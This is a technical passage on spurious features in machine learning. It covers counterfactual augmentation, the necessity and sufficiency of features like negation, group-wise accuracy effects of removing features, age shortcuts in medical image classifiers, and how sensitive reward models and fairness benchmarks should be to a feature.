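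New data can supply examples that no editor can produce. Träuble and colleagues found that a few labels could separate mixed factors after training. Pairs of images that share most of their factors, such as neighbouring frames from a video of a moving robot arm, can help during training. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) provides a theory of when such limited supervision guarantees separation.

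For chest X-rays, the most informative pairs would be AP and PA images of the same patient taken a short time apart, because they would show how the view changes the heart's outline while the heart stays the same. Real images have no editing side effects, so a developer could use them to test a generator as well as to train it. New data are less conclusive when one feature causes another, as age causes grey hair. They can show how common grey hair is at each age, but not how one man would look at two ages at the same moment.

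The developer has to choose the new examples deliberately, because another ordinary batch of hospital X-rays would contain much the same link between view and disease. The useful additions are PA views of enlarged hearts and AP views of normal hearts.

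## What happens when the new feature also carries real information about the label?

An edit that changes exactly one feature can still teach a model the wrong lesson, because some features with a spurious link to the label also help determine it. In natural language inference, for example, negation words such as "not" appear too often in pairs labeled "contradiction". But "not" also changes what a sentence means, so a classifier that ignored it would fail at the task.

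### Features that are necessary but not sufficient

In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) contrast "not" with a director's name in a film review. "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" stays positive whoever the director is. In their inference example, the second sentence, "The differential will not grow", contradicts the first, which describes a differential that compounds to a hefty sum over time. If "not" were blanked out, a reader couldn't determine the label, because the missing word might be "also".

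They describe the difference with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the feature were different, among examples that have both the feature and the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label, among examples that have neither:

$$\text{PN} = P\big(Y(X_i \neq x_i) \neq y \mid X_i = x_i, Y = y\big), \qquad \text{PS} = P\big(Y(X_i = x_i) = y \mid X_i \neq x_i, Y \neq y\big).$$

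Here $Y(\cdot)$ is the label the example would have after the change. A director's name scores low on both necessity and sufficiency. "Not" scores high on necessity but low on sufficiency, because its effect depends on the rest of the pair. To estimate necessity, Joshi and colleagues had a language model replace the feature in 20 random examples and relabeled the results by hand. They got 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap between the two sentences, and 0 for punctuation. The sample is very small, but the gap between 0 and 0.7 is unlikely to be due to chance.

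*Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) distinguishes two definitions of a spurious correlation. Under the first, every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious, so a good dataset would pair "not" equally often with each label. Under the second, a correlation is spurious only if it has no direct causal explanation. Joshi and colleagues argue that neither definition gives the right target for "not", because the label depends on the word and a good model's output should change when the word changes.

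This makes the flip rate hard to interpret. The ideal rate is zero for a director's name, but for "not", by the estimate above, even a perfect classifier would change its answer about 80% of the time. A better test keeps "not" in place and changes the words around it, though those words have their own features. In a test of this kind for word overlap, the HANS challenge set, RoBERTa got 56.2% of the non-entailment pairs right, compared with 93.6% on similar pairs from MNLI. HANS also requires understanding passive sentences and words like "probably", so the lower score is not entirely due to overlap.

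Data balancing, like augmentation, aims to remove the surplus association between a feature and the label, but it cannot supply knowledge that the training data lacks. Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa only on MNLI pairs with high word overlap, with the three labels equally common so that overlap did not predict the label. The model did poorly on pairs with low overlap, especially on entailment. When they repeated the experiment with a planted "!!" as the feature, performance was about the same with and without it. They suggest that high-overlap and low-overlap pairs require different knowledge. A high-overlap pair may require knowing that "whole week" means "entire week", while a low-overlap pair may require knowing that northern Canada is cold.

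Deleting the overlap feature from the classifier's internal representation was worse. Once overlap became hard to detect there, accuracy dropped sharply on the rarer combinations of overlap and label. Deleting the punctuation feature made no significant difference.

For augmentation, this rules out the simplest edit, deleting "not" and keeping the label, because most of the new labels would be wrong. Two other edits are useful. One keeps "not" and changes the other sentence, as Román Jaimes did with "nobody is". For example, if the first sentence said that the differential had reached its legal maximum, "The differential will not grow" would follow from it. The other edit deletes "not" and changes the label to match, which shows the model how the word affects the label. Neither edit will teach the model double negation unless someone writes examples of it. Joshi and colleagues called for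 counterfactuals that control one specific feature, but did not test any.

### What it costs to ignore an informative feature

The linear model from earlier puts a price on invariance. With equal weights of 1/3 on both features, the average squared error is 1/3 where the spurious feature keeps its original link to the label and 11/9 where the link is reversed. With a weight of 1/2 on the core feature alone, the error is 1/2 in both cases. If the link is reversed in a share $q$ of cases, ignoring the spurious feature pays when

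$$\frac{1-q}{3} + \frac{11q}{9} > \frac12, \qquad\text{that is, when } q > \frac{3}{16} \approx 19\%.$$

Judging by accuracy instead of squared error gives almost the same threshold.

A developer who knew $q$ could do better than either model by making counterfactuals a fraction $q$ of the training data. The weights then follow from the earlier formulas with $m = 1-2q$, and the error is $(2-m^2)/(4-m^2)$.

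| Cases reversed | Error, both features equally | Error, core feature only | Error, best weights | Best spurious weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 10% | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 19% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| 30% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The best weight on the spurious feature is zero only when the feature no longer predicts the label at all. *Entangled by Design* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for models that learn a task from a table of examples in their input, and adds that regularisation cannot remove the weight while the correlation remains.

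But $q$ is usually unknown. If a developer sets the weights for 19% and the link then reverses completely, the error is 0.76, compared with 0.50 for the core feature alone.

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) proposes relearning the link in each new setting, without new labels. A classifier that uses only stable features labels the new data, and a second classifier learns from those labels how the unstable features behave there, with a correction for the first classifier's mistakes. This is easy in the linear model, because the covariance between the two features is $1-2q$ and can be computed without labels. If the link has reversed completely, the covariance is $-1$, and the best weights, $(1/3, -1/3)$, give an error of 1/3 instead of 1/2.

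The proof requires that the stable features help predict the label in the new setting, that their relation to the label never changes, and that the stable and unstable features are independent among examples with the same label in the same setting. Chest X-rays violate the last condition, because the view changes the heart's apparent width even among patients with the same diagnosis. Negation also fits this condition poorly, because "not" changes what the other words imply.

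### Uneven losses across groups

Removing a spurious feature can reduce accuracy even when the core features contain everything needed to predict the label. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows this with a single training example. The target is $y = 2z_1 + 2z_2$, and the spurious feature is $s = z_1 + \alpha z_2$. The example has $z = (1, 0)$, so $s = 1$ and $y = 2$, and it contains no information about how $z_2$ affects $y$.

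Many sets of weights fit this example, and they assume that training picks the one with the smallest sum of squares. Without $s$, the model predicts $2z_1$. With $s$, it puts a weight of 1 on both $z_1$ and $s$, so it predicts $2z_1 + \alpha z_2$. If $\alpha$ is 2, this prediction is exactly right, and removing $s$ makes the model worse. If $\alpha$ is $-2$, the model is better off without $s$. We can't tell from the training example which case holds. With more features, $s$ can be a good guide to some and a bad guide to others, so removing it helps some groups and hurts others.

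In one experiment, Khani and Liang trained two versions of a small network, each on 1,000 labeled photographs, to predict whether a celebrity was wearing lipstick. One version also had an input indicating whether the person wore earrings.

| Group | Share of photographs | With earrings note | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
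| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

The average fell by one point, while individual groups gained as much as 26 points or lost as much as 11. Average accuracy recovered part of this loss, reaching 83.2%, when a network without the note was also trained on 50,000 more photographs labeled by the version with the note. The two mismatched groups kept their larger gains, but accuracy for people wearing both stayed at 85.2%. More training data also narrowed the gap between the two kinds of model in a separate experiment, which used handwritten digits.

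They also removed 17 identity terms, such as "gay", from comments that a classifier had to rate as toxic or not. Accuracy fell from 90.1% to 89.0%, but the classifier treated the groups more evenly, with the largest gap between terms in the share of toxic comments detected falling from 70.1 to 28.4 points. For comments that mentioned "gay", however, the share of toxic ones detected fell by 40 points, while the share of harmless ones passed rose by 19. Unlabeled data helped little. Some comments are toxic towards one group and harmless towards another, so the rest of the comment could not replace the information in the terms.

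### Age in retinal images

Age raises the same question in medicine. A classifier that detects glaucoma from photographs of the retina often performs worse when researchers remove information about age from its features. The classifier may have been treating older-looking eyes as diseased. Alternatively, removing age may also remove signs of disease, because glaucoma and ageing both change the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (Sharma, 2026) offers a test to distinguish these explanations. It calls the second one "overlap", but "shared biology" is clearer because "overlap" can also describe data that contain every combination of features.

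The test works as follows:

1. Turn each image into a list of features with a pretrained model, and train a simple classifier to detect the disease from them.
2. Find the direction in the features that separates people aged 60 or over from younger people, and the one that separates the sexes. Remove both, retrain the classifier, and record the change in AUROC, $\Delta$.
3. Pair each diseased patient with a healthy one of the same sex and within two years of the same age. Repeat step 2 on these pairs alone.
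4. Do the same with ages and sexes shuffled between patients, because removing any two directions costs a little accuracy. Subtract the average of $K = 20$ shuffles:

$$E = \Delta_{\text{matched}} - \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Delta_{\text{shuffled},k}.$$

Within the pairs, age and sex no longer predict the diagnosis, so a classifier gains nothing by using them as a stand-in for disease. If removing them still makes the classifier worse, and $E$ is clearly negative, the disease itself must share a direction with age or sex. Sharma averages $E$ over 20 random pairings.

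The two glaucoma datasets differ in how strongly age is linked to glaucoma. PAPILA has 420 eyes, 87 of them with glaucoma, and its healthy patients are younger than its diseased ones. ODIR-5K has 6,713 eyes, 316 of them with glaucoma, and the link with age is weak. Sharma also tested chest X-rays, and used three pretrained models for each kind of image. The table gives the range across the three models.

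| Task | Change in AUROC, all patients | $E$, matched on age | $E$, matched on age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma, PAPILA | −0.032 to −0.090 | +0.003 to +0.017 | – |
| Glaucoma, ODIR-5K | −0.008 to −0.022 | −0.008 to +0.001 | within 0.001 of zero |
| Enlarged heart | −0.016 to −0.026 | −0.002 to −0.008 | within 0.001 of zero |
| Fluid around the lungs | −0.013 to −0.022 | within 0.001 of zero | within 0.001 of zero |

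On PAPILA, the performance drop disappeared after matching on age, but the 79 available pairs were too few to match on sex as well. On ODIR-5K and for enlarged hearts, matching on age alone left a small drop that looked like shared biology, but it disappeared once the pairs also matched on sex. Sharma concludes that a shortcut best explains every drop.

Sharma checked the test on cases with known answers. Choosing younger healthy patients for ODIR-5K roughly doubled the performance lost on the full data when age and sex were removed, but barely changed $E$, as it should. Shifting the features of diseased eyes along the age direction, to imitate shared biology, made $E$ negative. But the test misses a lot of shared biology. With the larger shift, removing age and sex lowered performance on the full data by 0.125, yet $E$ was only −0.007, because the classifier rebuilt most of the lost signal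 from related features. Another way of planting shared biology produced no detectable effect, and a planted shortcut caused a false alarm in three of six trials with one model. Sharma therefore treats any effect smaller than 0.005 as undetectable. The results are good evidence of shortcuts, but much weaker evidence that glaucoma and ageing share nothing in these features.

Cataract is strongly related to age, yet the classifiers still scored about 0.96 on age-matched pairs, so they could detect it with little help from age. Sharma presents it as a disease without a shortcut. But removing age and sex lowered the scores by 0.010 to 0.012 on the full data and by essentially nothing after matching, the same pattern that counts as a shortcut elsewhere in the study.

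Fine-tuning had different effects on the two datasets. In three runs per dataset, Sharma updated the last four of the 24 blocks of RETFound, a model pretrained on retinal images.

| Measure | PAPILA, before | PAPILA, after | ODIR-5K, before | ODIR-5K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.826 | 0.827 to 0.837 | 0.827 | 0.910 to 0.912 |
| Correlation of score with age, eyes without glaucoma | 0.26 | 0.47 to 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
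| Loss of AUROC on age-matched eyes | 0.042 | 0.097 to 0.111 | 0.012 | 0.011 |

Fine-tuning on PAPILA left overall performance about the same but nearly doubled the link between a healthy eye's score and the patient's age. Fine-tuning on ODIR-5K greatly improved detection, and the improvement held on age-matched eyes. PAPILA is both smaller and more confounded than ODIR-5K, so this comparison does not show whether size or confounding caused the stronger link with age. Whatever the cause, AUROC on the original mix of patients would not have revealed it.

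The matched test cannot show whether a classifier should use age. Glaucoma becomes more common with age, and PAPILA strengthens that link because its healthy patients are younger. Matching removes both the real age difference and the one due to sampling, so the test treats reliance on either as a shortcut.

One way to keep the feature's real information about the label is to leave it out of the classifier and add it afterwards. Suppose an image multiplies the odds of glaucoma by ten, whatever the patient's age. If 1% of people at one age and 5% at another have the disease, the same image implies a probability of about 9% at the first age and 34% at the second. These figures are invented, but a clinic could use its own disease rates and change them without retraining the classifier.

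### How sensitive should the model be?

Researchers disagree about the right target once a feature carries some real information.

The best argument for invariance is that we don't need to know how the feature will behave in use. In the linear model, using the core feature alone gives an error of 1/2 whatever the share of reversed cases, and Veitch and colleagues prove more general guarantees under the conditions described earlier. They also note that when the feature is a protected attribute such as race, invariance is the same as counterfactual fairness, which means the decision about a person would not change if the attribute did. For example, a healthy older patient should not get a worse score because other older people are ill.

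On MNLI, Veitch and colleagues penalised BERT when its predictions differed between pairs with and without a negation word that had the same label. This raised accuracy on the worst-performing group with little loss in overall accuracy, even though negation can change the label. The model could still use "not", because the penalty allowed predictions to change when negation changed the label. When the penalty was too strong, the classifier gave every pair the same answer.

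Bharadwaj and colleagues instead take the human level of sensitivity as the target for reward models. Their best example is list formatting, where reward models preferred the structured version of a response 89.5% of the time and people did so about equally often. Pushing that rate down to 50% would make the models worse at predicting what people want. Training to reduce the models' preference for lists and sycophancy seemed to overcorrect.

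This target also has problems. People preferred the sycophantic version about half the time, but a developer may want a model that flatters less than people would like. The human level also depends on how one measures it. In the Skywork training data, when only one response contained jargon, people chose it 54.4% of the time. In pairs edited to differ mainly in jargon, the correlation between jargon and people's choices was lower. Jargon in ordinary responses may come with expertise that people value, so the edited pairs are probably a better measure of people's preference for jargon itself.

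Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that no single level is right, because the same feature should matter in some contexts and not in others. One of their questions concerns a clothing shop that bans headwear for its staff. Under American law the shop can forbid a baseball cap but may have to accommodate a hijab, so a model that ignored religion would get the question wrong.

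They wrote eight sets of 2,000 questions, half of which call for treating groups differently and half for treating them alike. Two of the ten models they tested in late 2024 scored at least 0.95 on existing fairness tests but seldom above 0.75 on the new measures. Instructions to avoid bias nearly always made models worse at recognising legitimate differences. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was. Instructions to pay more attention to differences led models to distinguish between groups even where they should not.

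These experiments changed prompts, not training data, but the same problem would affect augmentation that swaps groups everywhere and always keeps the label. To teach a rule that depends on context, a developer needs some edits that keep the label and some that change it. Swapping the applicant's religion in a question about who deserves a loan should leave the answer unchanged, but swapping the hijab for a second baseball cap in the question about headwear should change it. Someone has to decide in which questions the group should matter, and half of Wang and colleagues' question sets depend on disputed values, for example about who may wear a war bonnet to a costume party.
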